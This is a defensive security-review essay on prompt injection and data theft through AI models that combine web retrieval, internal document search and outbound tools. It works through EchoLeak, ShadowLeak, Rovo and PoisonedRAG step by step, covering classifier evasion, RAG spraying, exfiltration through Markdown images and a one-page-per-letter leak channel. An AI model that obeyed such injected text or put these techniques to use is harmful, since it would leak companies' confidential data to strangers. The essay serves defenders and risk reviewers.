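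OpenAI uses a web crawler to build a list of known public addresses and blocks ones that an agent has made up. According to daily.dev's summary of Rehberger's post, an attacker can still get around this with one page per letter, much as Ayush Paul did with Claude. The amount that can leak this way has a ceiling:

maximum leak in bits = number of requests × log₂(number of pages to choose from)

With 64 pages and five requests, an agent can leak at most 5 × 6 = 30 bits, or five characters from a 64-character alphabet. This is enough to reveal a discount but too little for the text of a contract, so a cap on requests is worthwhile. Rehberger also suggests using cached copies, which keep the request from reaching the attacker's server, and refusing to visit the same address twice in a session.

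#### Outbound traffic

The fetch tool has to reach the public web, so a network filter can't restrict it very tightly. But the chat window doesn't need to load images from outside servers, so the company can set a browser rule that allows images only from its own servers. This rule works whatever the model writes, and it is probably the easiest control in the table to implement.

#### Marking and separate contexts

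OpenClaw wraps fetched text in markers with a random boundary so a page can't imitate the end of its own wrapper. It also converts lookalike characters to standard ones and adds a security notice. The maintainers describe the wrapper as "soft guidance" that an adaptive attacker can weaken. This is consistent with the high attack rates that Nasr and colleagues measured against marking.

Deleting suspicious instructions instead would also remove legitimate text. Most matches in Google's first searches were harmless, and many were in articles about prompt injection. Unit 42's article opens with a notice that AI agents should not follow the commands it quotes.

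OpenClaw's maintainers recommend separate contexts for external content. In the example assistant, a second model without tools or access to the contract would read each page and answer a narrow question, such as whether Norvane Foods has announced a closure and on what date. The main model would receive only a yes or no and a date. This fixed format matters as much as the separation, because a free-text reply could pass on the stranger's instruction. The search results need the same treatment because their extracts are also outside text. The answer could still be false, a risk the account manager can reduce by checking a second source.

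### Questions a reviewer should be able to answer

- What could a search query contain after the assistant has read a contract, and how long does the search provider keep it?
- Can titles and extracts from any website reach the model, even if a domain list restricts fetching?
- Where does the fetch tool run, and what does it do when a public page redirects to a private address?
- Does the model receive raw HTML, plain text or a rendered snapshot, and does the log keep a copy?
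- Which sources can add an address to the permitted set, and how many requests can the assistant make in one session?
- Does the chat window, or anything else that displays an answer, load outside addresses automatically?
- Which tools can the assistant still use after it has read a stranger's page?

### Residual-risk finding for the example assistant

In the starting configuration, anyone who can put text on a public page can try to steal the contracts that an account manager can open. The only preventive control is the provider's training against injection, which nobody has tested on this assistant. If the assistant follows a stranger's instruction, nothing stops it from sending a contract out by email or in web addresses. Impact and the likelihood that an attempt succeeds are both High, so the residual risk is Very High, or 9 on MATRA's scale. The expected number of attempts is unknown,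 since scans of the public web found very few pages designed to extract data but would probably miss one aimed at this company. Search queries can also reveal contract details to the search provider without any attack. The company should not accept this risk as it stands. It should block outside email, limit fetching to addresses from the assistant's own web search, refuse private addresses after every redirect and stop the chat window from loading outside images. If tests confirm that all four controls work, a stranger could still cause a false answer or learn a few characters from the assistant's choice of pages. Search queries could also still reveal contract details until the company filters them or separates web research from document search.

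## The threat model for internal data access, and how it differs from the web's

A reviewer of internal data access must first ask whether an employee may read the data, a question that doesn't arise for web retrieval because web pages are public. On every search, the example assistant's document search must return the contracts an account manager may open and withhold the rest. If it fails to withhold one, the company has a leak even without an attacker. Outsiders can also attack through this tool, because some of the files on the shared drive came from them.

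### How an internal search works

The example assistant doesn't read the whole shared drive whenever somebody asks a question. An indexer, a program that runs in advance, reads the files, cuts the text into passages and stores a copy of each passage in a search index. Most indexes also store an embedding of each passage, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search turns the question into an embedding as well and looks for the closest passages, often by cosine similarity:

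similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are two embeddings. The score is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the meanings diverge, so a search for a question about "ending the agreement early" can return a clause headed "Termination".

The shared drive checks permissions whenever someone opens a file, but it can't check who reads a copy in the index. In permission-aware retrieval, the index keeps its own copy of the permissions and the search applies them. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes one version. The indexer can collect permissions automatically from sources such as SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but the company has to supply them for sources without a built-in access model.

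When the account manager searches, four things happen:

1. The tool platform sends the query together with the account manager's identity.
2. The search service works out which groups that person belongs to.
3. The service removes every passage that person may not read.
4. The remaining passages enter the model's context, and the model writes an answer.

The application has to take the user's identity from the login session. According to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, an application that searches Amazon's Bedrock knowledge base passes the user's email address, and Bedrock looks up that user's groups in the data it has already collected. If the model could fill in the address as a tool argument, an injected instruction could make it enter the finance director's address and retrieve the director's documents.

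The filtering has to happen before the passages reach the model, because a model that has read a restricted passage may disclose it even if its instructions forbid this. The search also has to fail safely. Microsoft says that Azure AI Search returns an error instead of a partly filtered list if it can't evaluate permissions. Employees temporarily lose the search, which is better than searching without a filter.

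Once a contract is in the assistant's context, the drive's permissions no longer control where the contract's text goes. The assistant can put it in an answer, an email or a web address.

### Oversharing and stale permissions

Permission-aware retrieval enforces whatever permissions exist, including bad ones. Suppose somebody shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company in 2019. Few employees would have found it by browsing, but now anyone can ask the assistant what the sales director earns. The permission filter is working correctly, so testing it won't reveal the problem.

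In *RovoBlast*, the data security company Varonis reports asking Atlassian's assistant Rovo which sources it could read. Rovo listed Atlassian's own products (including the Jira task tracker and the Confluence wiki), Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, databases, uploaded files and web pages. Rovo follows the permissions in each product, so a single employee's account can reach these sources without any flaw in access control.

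A reviewer can look for oversharing by signing in as a new employee with no special access and searching for salaries, passwords, disciplinary cases and customer prices. The proper fix is to correct the permissions on the drive. Excluding a folder from the index is quicker and suits material that nobody needs to search.

The search index can also hold outdated permissions when those on the drive are correct. Microsoft states that search uses sensitivity labels, which mark how confidential a file is, as they stood when the indexer last ran. Changes to SharePoint permissions likewise affect search results only once the index has synchronised them. If the example company's indexer ran once a day, an account manager who moved to another team could keep finding their old customers' contracts for up to 24 hours, plus the time the run takes. If permission changes happened at random times, the average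 wait would be about 12 hours.

People who leave the company lose access when their login is disabled, so the delay mainly affects people who change roles. The reviewer should measure it by removing a test user's access to a file, then repeating a search as that user until the file no longer appears in the results. Changes to group membership need a separate test, because the service may collect those on a different schedule.

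Long permission lists are another weak point. For SharePoint files, Azure AI Search supports up to 1,000 permission entries per file, and Microsoft warns that the service might not enforce entries beyond that limit. A file with that many entries probably needs simpler permissions anyway.

#### A confidentiality policy that failed

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a failure of this kind in early 2026. Companies can label emails as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from using them. A code error made Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails in users' Sent and Draft folders despite the policy. The problem was identified on 21 January, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Microsoft was rolling out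 a fix by 10 February.

The harm was that confidential text entered an assistant's context even though the company had forbidden it. The text came from the users' own folders, so the reports don't describe one employee reading another's mail. But once the text was in the context, an injection could have reached it, or the user could have pasted the summary somewhere else.

After the fix, Office365ITPros asked Copilot about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents because of the label. That reply is harmless when the user wrote the email. But if someone asked about a planned redundancy they weren't entitled to know about, the same reply would confirm that a document about it exists, so it is safer for the search to return nothing.

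### Software that acts with someone else's privileges

A search service often runs under its own account, which can read more than any one employee can. It then has to check each request against the employee's permissions. Otherwise it becomes a confused deputy and can use its own access to return documents the employee isn't allowed to read.

Snowflake, a cloud data platform, had this problem in its Cortex Search service. Nudge Security's *Snowflake Cortex AI Search service can expose sensitive data* (2025) reports that the service ran queries with the privileges of whoever had created it, not those of the person searching. If an administrator had set it up, any employee with permission to use it could see personal or financial data that Snowflake's masking rules would normally hide from them. Cyera, the security company that found the problem, called it "unexpected behavior".

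Snowflake's customers have to fix this themselves. Cyera's *Unexpected behavior in Snowflake’s Cortex AI* advises them to create the service under an account that can read only what the search needs, to leave sensitive columns out of the index, and to be careful about who can use it. In general, everyone who can use such a search can read everything in its index.

The other kind of confused deputy is the model. Willison, in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, describes a demonstration against Atlassian's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. An outsider submits a support ticket that contains instructions. When an employee asks an AI tool to process the ticket, the model follows the instructions with the employee's privileges and copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

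Every permission check passes in this attack because the employee is entitled to both the data and the ticket. Blocking outside email and web requests wouldn't help either, since the support system itself sends replies to outsiders. The company has to follow David C's advice and limit what the model can do after it reads text written by an outsider.

### Leakage between customers

Most companies rent their internal systems from providers that store many customers' data on shared infrastructure. Each customer's separate area is called a tenant. A bug in the separation between tenants can expose one customer's data to another, however carefully both have set their permissions.

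Asana, which sells project-management software, introduced an optional MCP server in May 2025. On 4 June the company found a logic flaw that could have shown some customers' data to users in other organisations. The flaw was a bug, not the result of an outside attack. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that about 1,000 customers were affected, and lists task details, project metadata, comments and uploaded files among the data. According to SANS's *NewsBites*, Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand.

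In a notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana said only that the bug "could have potentially exposed" information, so the notice doesn't establish that anyone read another company's projects.

A more serious claim about Rovo appeared in September 2026. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) summarises a researcher's report that simple misconfigurations gave access to other organisations' sessions, and that code could be run inside them. The finding was rated Critical, and OffSeq listed no fix. The evidence is much weaker than for Asana, because OffSeq's entry is a machine-written summary of a Reddit post.

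A customer can do little to prevent such bugs, but it can ask how the provider tests tenant separation, keep the most sensitive documents out of the connected service, and make sure it can disconnect the service quickly. Before the example company connects a rented search index to its assistant, the reviewer should record this risk separately, since no setting on the shared drive reduces it.

### Planted documents

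An attacker who can add a document to the index can influence every later answer that draws on that document. In the best-known early demonstration, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), planting five texts for each target question in a collection of millions led models of the time to give the attacker's chosen answer in about 90% of cases. Each text had to resemble the question closely enough for the search to return it, and then had to persuade the model.

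Those attackers knew the questions in advance, a condition that later work relaxed. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes "RAG spraying", in which one long message covers many subjects so that at least one of its passages matches whatever the employee asks. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text to work from.) Ravia's team also found that swapping a few characters, such as "5" for "s", could lower the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy to 0.7. A model can still read the altered copy, so an attacker could scatter many versions of the same instruction across the index. The team didn't need this trick, because ordinary headings on different subjects worked.

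The attacker's aim also changes, from causing a false answer to stealing data. In August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* showed how hidden instructions in a file made Rovo send Jira tickets and Confluence pages to an outside server.

A planted document tends to last longer than a hostile web page. Dehghantanha lists the index as the place where such an attack persists, and silent corruption and delayed triggers as its effects. Suppose a supplier sends the example company a file that gives the wrong discount for Norvane Foods, and an employee saves it. Any account manager who asks about that discount could get the wrong figure months later. The company can limit the damage by recording who supplied each file and which passages went into each answer. If someone finds a bad file, the company can trace the affected answers, but it also has to remove the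 file's passages from the index.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Stolen embeddings can reveal the text of the documents they were made from, but a company may protect them less carefully than the documents because they look like meaningless numbers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists embedding leakage among the weaknesses of retrieval systems. In an attack called embedding inversion, someone who has stolen the embeddings and can use the same embedding model guesses a passage, embeds the guess, compares it with the stolen embedding, and revises it until the two nearly match. In 2023, Morris and colleagues used a trained version of this search to recover 92% of 32-token passages word for word.

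Longer passages are harder to recover exactly, but an attacker may need only a name and a price. An embedding can also be larger than its text. One with 1,536 numbers at four bytes each takes up 6,144 bytes, about twice as much as a 500-word passage.

For the example assistant, embedding inversion is probably a minor risk, because its index also stores the text of each passage, and a thief who copied the index could simply read it. The attack matters more when a company sends embeddings to an outside provider on the understanding that the provider never receives the documents. Embeddings should have the same access rules, encryption and deletion dates as the text they came from.

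### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) combined an outsider's message with an internal assistant's access to company data. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could email an employee, and Copilot could search that employee's mailbox, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats.

The attack had to get past several safeguards, and Ravia's account explains how it passed each one.

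1. **The injection filter.** Microsoft used a classifier to block injected instructions. The attackers wrote the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, so the classifier let it through.
2. **Retrieval.** The email repeated its instructions under headings such as employee onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence. When the employee asked Copilot about one of these subjects, the search returned part of the email along with internal documents.
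3. **The link filter.** The email told the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it at the end of a web address. Copilot removed ordinary outside links from its answers, but missed a Markdown format that gives the address on a separate line.
4. **The click.** A link would have needed the employee to click it. The attackers used the same format for an image, which the browser loads automatically.
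5. **The browser rule.** Copilot's page accepted images only from a list of approved domains. One of them hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request. The image pointed to that service, which passed the request and the stolen data on to the attacker's server.

The email also told its recipient never to mention it "for compliance reasons", so Copilot didn't name it as a source. The attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, including earlier chat messages and retrieved files. "Zero-click" means the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into its context.

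According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Microsoft began repairs by April and completed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

#### How severe it was

The GCVE (2025) vulnerability database lists two CVSS scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 (Critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (High) from the National Vulnerability Database. Both organisations agree that the attacker needed no account and the victim did not have to do anything. They disagree on whether the attack harmed integrity and on Scope, which scorers in Wunder and colleagues' study also rated differently. Changing only Scope to match Microsoft's rating would raise the lower score to 8.6, and also using Microsoft's Low rating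 for integrity would raise it to 9.3.

The record also includes an automated forecast, dated 16 November 2026, of a 7.2% chance of exploitation. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers about 18 months earlier, so a company that used this forecast to set priorities would spend time on a flaw that no longer affects it and that it can't fix itself.

#### Which controls would have helped

Ravia says that no setting available to administrators at the time could have prevented the attack. Administrators can now use a Microsoft data loss prevention policy to exclude outside emails from the material Copilot uses. This closes the attacker's route, but it also prevents Copilot from summarising a customer's message.

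Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from internal text in the prompt, filtering the outside text better and tightening the browser rule. The first two make an attack less likely to work, while the third blocks a route for sending data out. EchoLeak sent data out through an approved address, so the example company's rule against loading outside images is only as effective as its list of permitted servers. The reviewer should check whether any permitted server will fetch an address that someone else supplies, as link-preview services do.

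Copilot had related problems before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an email attack that hid stolen data in a link the user had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports another one-click data theft, so fixing individual exfiltration routes has not solved the problem.

### The two reviews compared

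| Question | Web retrieval | Internal data access |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write the content? | Anyone who can publish or post on a page | Employees, and outsiders whose mail, tickets or files the company stores |
| Who may read it? | Anyone | Only the people its permissions allow |
| Whose identity makes the request? | A service account with no access to company systems | The employee, or a service account that filters on the employee's behalf |
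| What does the request reveal? | Search terms to the search provider, and page addresses to website owners | Search terms to whoever runs the index or reads its logs |
| What harm is likely? | An injection that misuses the other tools, or a false answer | Disclosure to the wrong employee or customer, or an injection that arrives beside private data |
| What is the strongest control? | Fixed limits on where the assistant can send data | Correct permissions, applied before text reaches the model |
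| What evidence should the reviewer collect? | Stored page text, and tests of redirects and blocked addresses | Searches by test users with different roles, the delay after a permission changes, and a list of folders with outsiders' files |
| What usually remains? | False answers, revealing queries and small leaks through page choice | Overshared files nobody has found, the indexing delay and outsiders' text in ordinary folders |

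Someone who understands networks can test most of the web column, but only the people who own the internal documents can say whether the permissions are right. For example, a security engineer would probably have to ask the sales director who should see the Norvane contract.

### Should internal content count as trusted?

Some specialists trust internal content more because its authors are known. Dehghantanha takes a version of this view, contrasting hostile web content with vetted collections, although the survey also counts uploads and emails as hostile. The distinction is reasonable because only a few thousand employees can edit the example company's wiki, while anyone can publish a web page. An employee who plants an instruction also leaves a name in the edit history and may lose their job, a risk outsiders don't face.

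Others treat all retrieved text as untrusted. The security vendor Cycode's guide, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, advises assuming that anything an agent reads, including its own memory, could be hostile. Natanzi and Tang put emails, PDFs and support tickets in the same class as web pages because an outsider can control their contents. EchoLeak began with an email, the Atlassian demonstration with a ticket, and PromptArmor's attack on Rovo with an uploaded file. In all three cases, the text reached the model through a system that only employees could query.

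Even a small share of outside files can affect many searches. Suppose 4% of the passages in the example company's index come from outsiders and a search returns ten passages. If the ten were a random selection, the chance that at least one came from an outsider would be:

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

A question about a supplier would return far more outside text than that, and a question about the holiday policy would return far less. A reviewer who assumes that employees wrote everything on the shared drive would be right about the results of only some searches.

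The objection to labelling every passage "untrusted" is that the tool platform can then no longer use labels to decide which actions to allow and which to hold for approval. It must either require approval for every email that follows a search, which wears people out, or allow them all.

Much of the disagreement goes away if a reviewer asks whether the text is being trusted as evidence or as instructions. A known author is a good reason to believe a document, but not to let it choose the assistant's next action. The pricing team's own list is better evidence of a price than a stranger's page. But an instruction in that list to email someone has no more authority than the same instruction on a website, since the author may have pasted it from a supplier's message or lost control of an account.

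The stricter side therefore has the better argument about instructions. Known authorship should still affect the likelihood rating. A reviewer can reasonably rate an injection as less likely through a wiki page that only employees edit than through a supplier's file. The supplier's file may deserve a higher rating than a random web page, because its author knows which company will read it.

The company should label passages by who wrote them, not by where they are stored. A folder that only the pricing team can edit could count as employee-written. A file from outside the company or of unknown origin should count as outside text. These labels will sometimes be wrong because people copy and paste, so they shouldn't be the only protection for a contract.

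### What changes when the assistant has both

If two teams at the example company review the assistant's retrieval tools separately, before anyone connects the email tool, both can honestly approve what they reviewed.

| Tools connected | Outsiders' text | Private data in reach | Way out | Worst result of an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and page fetch | Web pages | Only what the employee types | Queries and page addresses | Usually a false answer |
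| Document search | Suppliers' files | Every contract the account manager can open | None, if the chat window blocks outside images | A false answer |
| All three | Web pages and suppliers' files | Every contract the account manager can open | Queries and page addresses | Contracts go to a stranger |

Separate reviews of web and document retrieval miss the risk of data theft because the web tool has no access to anything worth stealing and the document tool has no way to send anything out. An assistant with both tools has the whole lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out), even without email. Although neither tool has changed, the architecture no longer rules out the theft of contracts, and the risk is now Very High (9) on MATRA's scale.

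The combination also creates an attack route that neither team would have tested. An instruction in a supplier's file can make the assistant send a contract out through page fetch. Screening web pages for hostile text wouldn't stop this, because the hostile text comes from the shared drive.

ShadowLeak followed the same pattern in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an email with hidden instructions that told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing their contents. The request came from the agent's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. There was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

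#### Settings that don't match capabilities

Rovo shows why a joint review has to test the tools together and not just read the settings page. Atlassian lets an organisation switch off Rovo's web search, but PromptArmor reports that its data-theft attack still worked with web search off, because the setting did not remove the tool that opens search results. That tool would open any address, including one the agent had just made up. A user who returned to the chat later saw ordinary ticket suggestions and no sign of the theft.

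PromptArmor reported the bypass to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and published it on 5 August, saying that Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News (2026) notes that no one else had confirmed the bypass and that its later status was unknown. Varonis found a second Rovo flaw, in which a link could load an attacker's prompt into Rovo and one click by a signed-in user would run it. The bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd rated the report P2, the second-highest of its five priority levels, and Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July. Neither report described an attack on a real organisation.

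Until Atlassian confirms a fix for the first flaw, customers' main option is to reduce access. Rovo is on by default in paid plans, and The Hacker News points out that blocking it for one Jira product doesn't remove its shared search and chat if another Jira product on the same site still has Rovo enabled. An administrator who blocks it for only one product could easily believe that the attack route is closed.

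#### Running the joint review

Checking every pair of tools soon becomes impractical, since four tools make six pairs but 20 make 190. It would also miss some attacks that need three tools. A simpler method is to record three things about each tool: whether it brings in outsiders' text, whether it opens private data, and whether anything it does can be seen outside the company. If the tools in a set together meet all three conditions, the set needs a joint review, even if each tool has already passed its own.

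For the example assistant, the reviewer could put a harmless test instruction in a supplier's file and a unique made-up phrase in a test contract. The reviewer then uses an account manager's account to ask an ordinary question about that supplier, and looks for the phrase in search queries, page requests, image addresses and emails, using the logs of whichever service makes each request. The reviewer should repeat the test with the instruction on a web page, and again with each relevant setting switched off.

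The joint review also finds a gap in the web controls proposed earlier. They block outside email, but the assistant can still email colleagues who aren't allowed to open the account manager's contracts. An attacker gains little from having a contract sent to a warehouse clerk, unless the attacker is a contractor with a company mailbox. An accident seems more likely, such as a summary sent to a mailing list that includes people without access to the contract. The tool platform can reduce this risk by sending colleagues a link to the document instead of its text. The shared drive then checks each recipient's current permissions when they open the link, which the index can't always do.

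Approval should cover the exact set of tools and settings tested. If the company later lets the assistant read employees' inboxes, outsiders could put text into its context by sending an email, as in EchoLeak, without needing an employee to save their file. The earlier approval would no longer apply.

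## What a residual-risk record should contain

The residual-risk record lists the exact set of tools and settings a company has approved, so that people can tell later whether the approval still applies. They use the record to make four decisions, often months apart, and those decisions determine what it should contain.

| Decision | Who makes it | Fields it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Should the company run the assistant with this risk? | The accepting person | Scenario, assets, rating before and after controls, uncertainty |
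| Is the rating right? | A second reviewer | Attacker and access, controls with proof that they work, method, test evidence with model version and date |
| Does the approval still apply? | Anyone who changes the assistant | Accepting person, expiry date, review triggers |
| What should happen if something goes wrong? | Whoever is on call | Owner, monitoring, fallback |

The record should include the rating before controls, even though the company never intends to run the assistant without them, because that rating shows how much depends on the controls. The company needs to test an email block regularly if the block lowers a risk from Very High to Moderate, but not if the risk would be Moderate without it.

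For each control, the record should include what the testers tried, how many times, on what date and against which version. An entry such as "Email block enabled" gives only the setting, which isn't evidence that the block works. The record should also include whether each control fails safely.

The owner keeps the controls working and watches the logs, while the person who accepts the risk is accountable for the loss if the controls fail. Giving both roles to one person removes a useful check, because the owner would be judging their own work.

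W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide*, written for groups that develop web standards, adds two items that reviewers easily forget: assumptions, and responsibilities left to other parties. The example company assumes that its model provider won't change the model without notice, and it relies on the search provider to protect its employees' queries. If either assumption is wrong, the rating could be wrong even when all the company's own controls work.

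### OpenClaw's entries for prompt injection

OpenClaw's threat model is public, so anyone can compare its entries with this list. Each entry has seven rows: an identifier from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, a description, the attack vector, the affected components, the current mitigations, the residual risk and recommendations. The format is easy to scan and puts the mitigations directly above the residual risk, so a reader can judge whether the mitigations justify the rating.

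The maintainers rewrote both prompt injection entries between February and September 2026. The earlier text comes from OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026).

| Entry | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection: mitigations | Pattern detection and markers around outside text | The same, plus the resistance of frontier models |
| Direct injection: residual risk | Critical, because the controls detect attacks without blocking them | "Model-tier dependent": low single-digit success rates on recommended models, but above 80% for adaptive attackers |
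| Indirect injection: mitigations | Markers and a security notice | Markers that are harder to imitate, cleaned-up characters, the notice and model resistance |
| Indirect injection: residual risk | High, because the model may ignore the markers | "Model-tier dependent": recommended models mostly respect the markers, but an adaptive attacker can weaken them |

"Model-tier dependent" is useful because it shows readers that choosing a cheaper or older model increases the risk. The September text also cites evidence, while the February text only gave reasons. But "model-tier dependent" is a worse rating than February's because it isn't one of the four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) that OpenClaw's *Contributing to the threat model* defines. A manager can't compare it with a limit on acceptable risk or sort it against other entries.

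The two success rates in the direct injection entry are also easy to misread. The low one is the rate per attempt in the 2026 competition, and the high one comes from long searches against published defences, mostly on other models. The entry calls the competition's attacks "organic", although the participants were deliberately trying to break the models. Neither figure measures how often an adaptive attacker would succeed against a model that OpenClaw recommends today.

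The entry names two tested models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but doesn't name the recommended ones. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* advises users to choose the latest-generation, best-tier model for any agent with tools. The recommended model therefore changes with each release, while the test results still come from older models. A more useful entry would give a risk level for each named model and configuration, such as "High on any model if the agent can send messages without approval".

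The entries in OpenClaw's threat model have no owner, accepting person, test date or expiry date. Some of that is reasonable, because OpenClaw's maintainers can't accept a risk on behalf of everyone who installs the software. The missing dates are harder to defend. The threat model's index page was labelled "1.0-draft" in both February and late November, and the maintainers have removed the line that gave the date of the last update. Someone who cites "version 1.0-draft" could therefore mean either the February text or the November one.

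The index page also still rates direct injection Critical, so a reader who stops there never sees the low success rate in the entry.

#### Mitigations that may be switched off

A residual-risk record should list only mitigations that the reader actually has. For attacks that manipulate a tool's arguments, OpenClaw lists approval prompts for dangerous commands as a mitigation, and rates the residual risk High because the prompts rely on the user's judgement. But according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the default for a single trusted operator is to run commands on the host computer without any approval prompt, so the user has no chance to judge them.

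OpenClaw's threat model diagram shows the sandbox as the default, but its prompt injection page describes it as opt-in. Anyone who copies OpenClaw's mitigations into a company record should first check each one on the installed copy.

The mitigations for direct injection also include a rule that an injection without a boundary bypass is out of scope for vulnerability reports. This rule defines what researchers should report but doesn't make an attack any harder.

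The entry for commands that evade the approval list records a new control better, because it includes both the change and the reason the rating stayed the same. In February, OpenClaw rated the residual risk High because nothing cleaned up disguised commands. The maintainers have since added software that does, but they kept the High rating and explained that the software reduces the problem without eliminating it.

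### Injection reports that OpenClaw closes

OpenClaw's maintainers close injection reports that don't involve bypassing a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox, because they expect users to assume that attackers can manipulate the model.

They do accept injection reports when the attack gets past a guard. OSV's *OpenClaw*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a tool that let an agent change OpenClaw's configuration. The guard meant to protect the operator's settings didn't cover several of them, including the sandbox policy and authentication. An injected model with access to the tool could change those settings permanently. The flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0 (Medium) and was fixed in version 2026.4.20.

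OSV (2026) lists a related flaw, rated high. The maintainers fixed it in version 2026.4.23, this time by replacing the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones. They kept the high rating because the model "is not a trusted principal" in OpenClaw's security model, so the guard was the boundary between the model and the operator.

Under the rule, there will probably be no advisory when an injected agent misuses a tool it has permission to use. A company that reopens its records only when an advisory appears would then never review this risk. The company needs its own record for harm done through permitted tools, with review triggers that don't depend on the vendor.

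### Acceptance with triggers in Apache Magpie

The threat model for Apache Magpie (2026), another open-source project, comes closer to a full record. Magpie is a set of agent instructions and tools that software maintainers run on their own computers to handle security reports, code reviews and releases. Its threat model, revised in November, identifies the exact version of the code it covers and includes a dated change log.

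The project lists 11 gaps that its security team accepts, each with a reason and a trigger for reconsidering it. For example, a maintainer can loosen the sandbox on their own computer, and the project's automated checks cover only the shared settings. The team accepts this gap because it can't stop maintainers from changing their own settings, and would reconsider if there were a way to verify the settings in use. A trigger like this is specific enough for somebody to notice when it happens.

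Magpie also records the basis for each claim: project documentation, a maintainer's dated confirmation, an assumption or an inference from the code. Under its current policy, the project can't close a security report based on an assumption or an inference. The same labels would suit a company's record, which often doesn't distinguish what a provider has claimed from what the company has tested.

Before publishing, the maintainers checked how the draft would classify about 40 past issues. Three of its claims would have led them to dismiss problems that the project had fixed, so they narrowed those claims. A company could test its own acceptance rules in the same way, by checking whether they would have let it accept the risk behind an incident it has already had.

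Magpie's accepted gaps still have no likelihood or impact ratings, no named person who accepted the risk and no expiry dates. Expiry dates are needed because revision triggers can fail. One trigger is a quarterly red-team exercise, but nobody has scheduled it, which is itself one of the 11 gaps. An expiry date would reopen the record even if the exercise never took place.

### The AIVSS report format and release gates

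OWASP provides a machine-readable format for AIVSS assessments. It requires the system's name, the date and the assessor. For each weakness, it also requires an identifier, a risk category, the CVSS score and answers, the ten agent factors, the threat multiplier and the resulting scores. A second reviewer can use these to repeat the calculation.

The scenario description and the system version are optional. There are no fields for the AIVSS version, the controls, the test evidence, the owner, the person who accepted the risk or the expiry date. The mitigation factor appears only as a number, so a reader can see that an assessor claimed strong mitigation but not which control the assessor based that on.

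The format can check only whether values are present and within range, not whether the arithmetic is correct, although OWASP says it ensures consistent calculation. An assessor could enter the example assistant's 8.9 as 3.9 with the severity "Low", and the file would still pass. A mitigation factor of 0.75 would also pass, although AIVSS defines only 0.67, 0.83 and 1.00. A company that collects these files should recalculate every score automatically.

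The format allows extra fields, so a company can add the missing ones without breaking compatibility. The AIVSS score then becomes one line in the record, under "method and rating".

OWASP's release process involves three groups. A governance board of senior staff, including the security chief, lawyers and a business leader, decides which types of agent the company allows and what controls each risk tier needs. A classification committee rates each agent High, Moderate or Low, and the rating determines how much testing the agent gets. A small release committee approves high-risk agents before they go live.

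OWASP doesn't say which AIVSS scores correspond to which tier, so two companies could assign a score of 8.9 to different tiers. Three groups are also a lot for a company with one assistant. Khoo and colleagues propose a lighter arrangement, in which developers declare an agent's capabilities, risks and controls on a simple form, which a central team checks. Either arrangement needs a named person to accept the risk, because a committee is hard to hold to account when each member thought someone else had examined the decision.

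### Acceptance under NIST, ISO and the EU AI Act

US federal agencies follow NIST's Risk Management Framework, SP 800-37, under which a senior "authorizing official" decides whether to accept the risk. Staff can prepare the case, but the official can't delegate that decision. The authorisation either ends on a set date or continues under regular monitoring.

ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, requires risk owners to approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks. An ISO risk owner has authority over the risk, so they correspond to the accepting person in this section. A company that uses ISO's terms should relabel the fields so that the wrong person doesn't sign.

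Article 9 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make a similar judgement. They must manage risk throughout the system's life and reduce it until they can judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Article sets no numerical threshold. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it would not normally apply to the theft of a company's price list.

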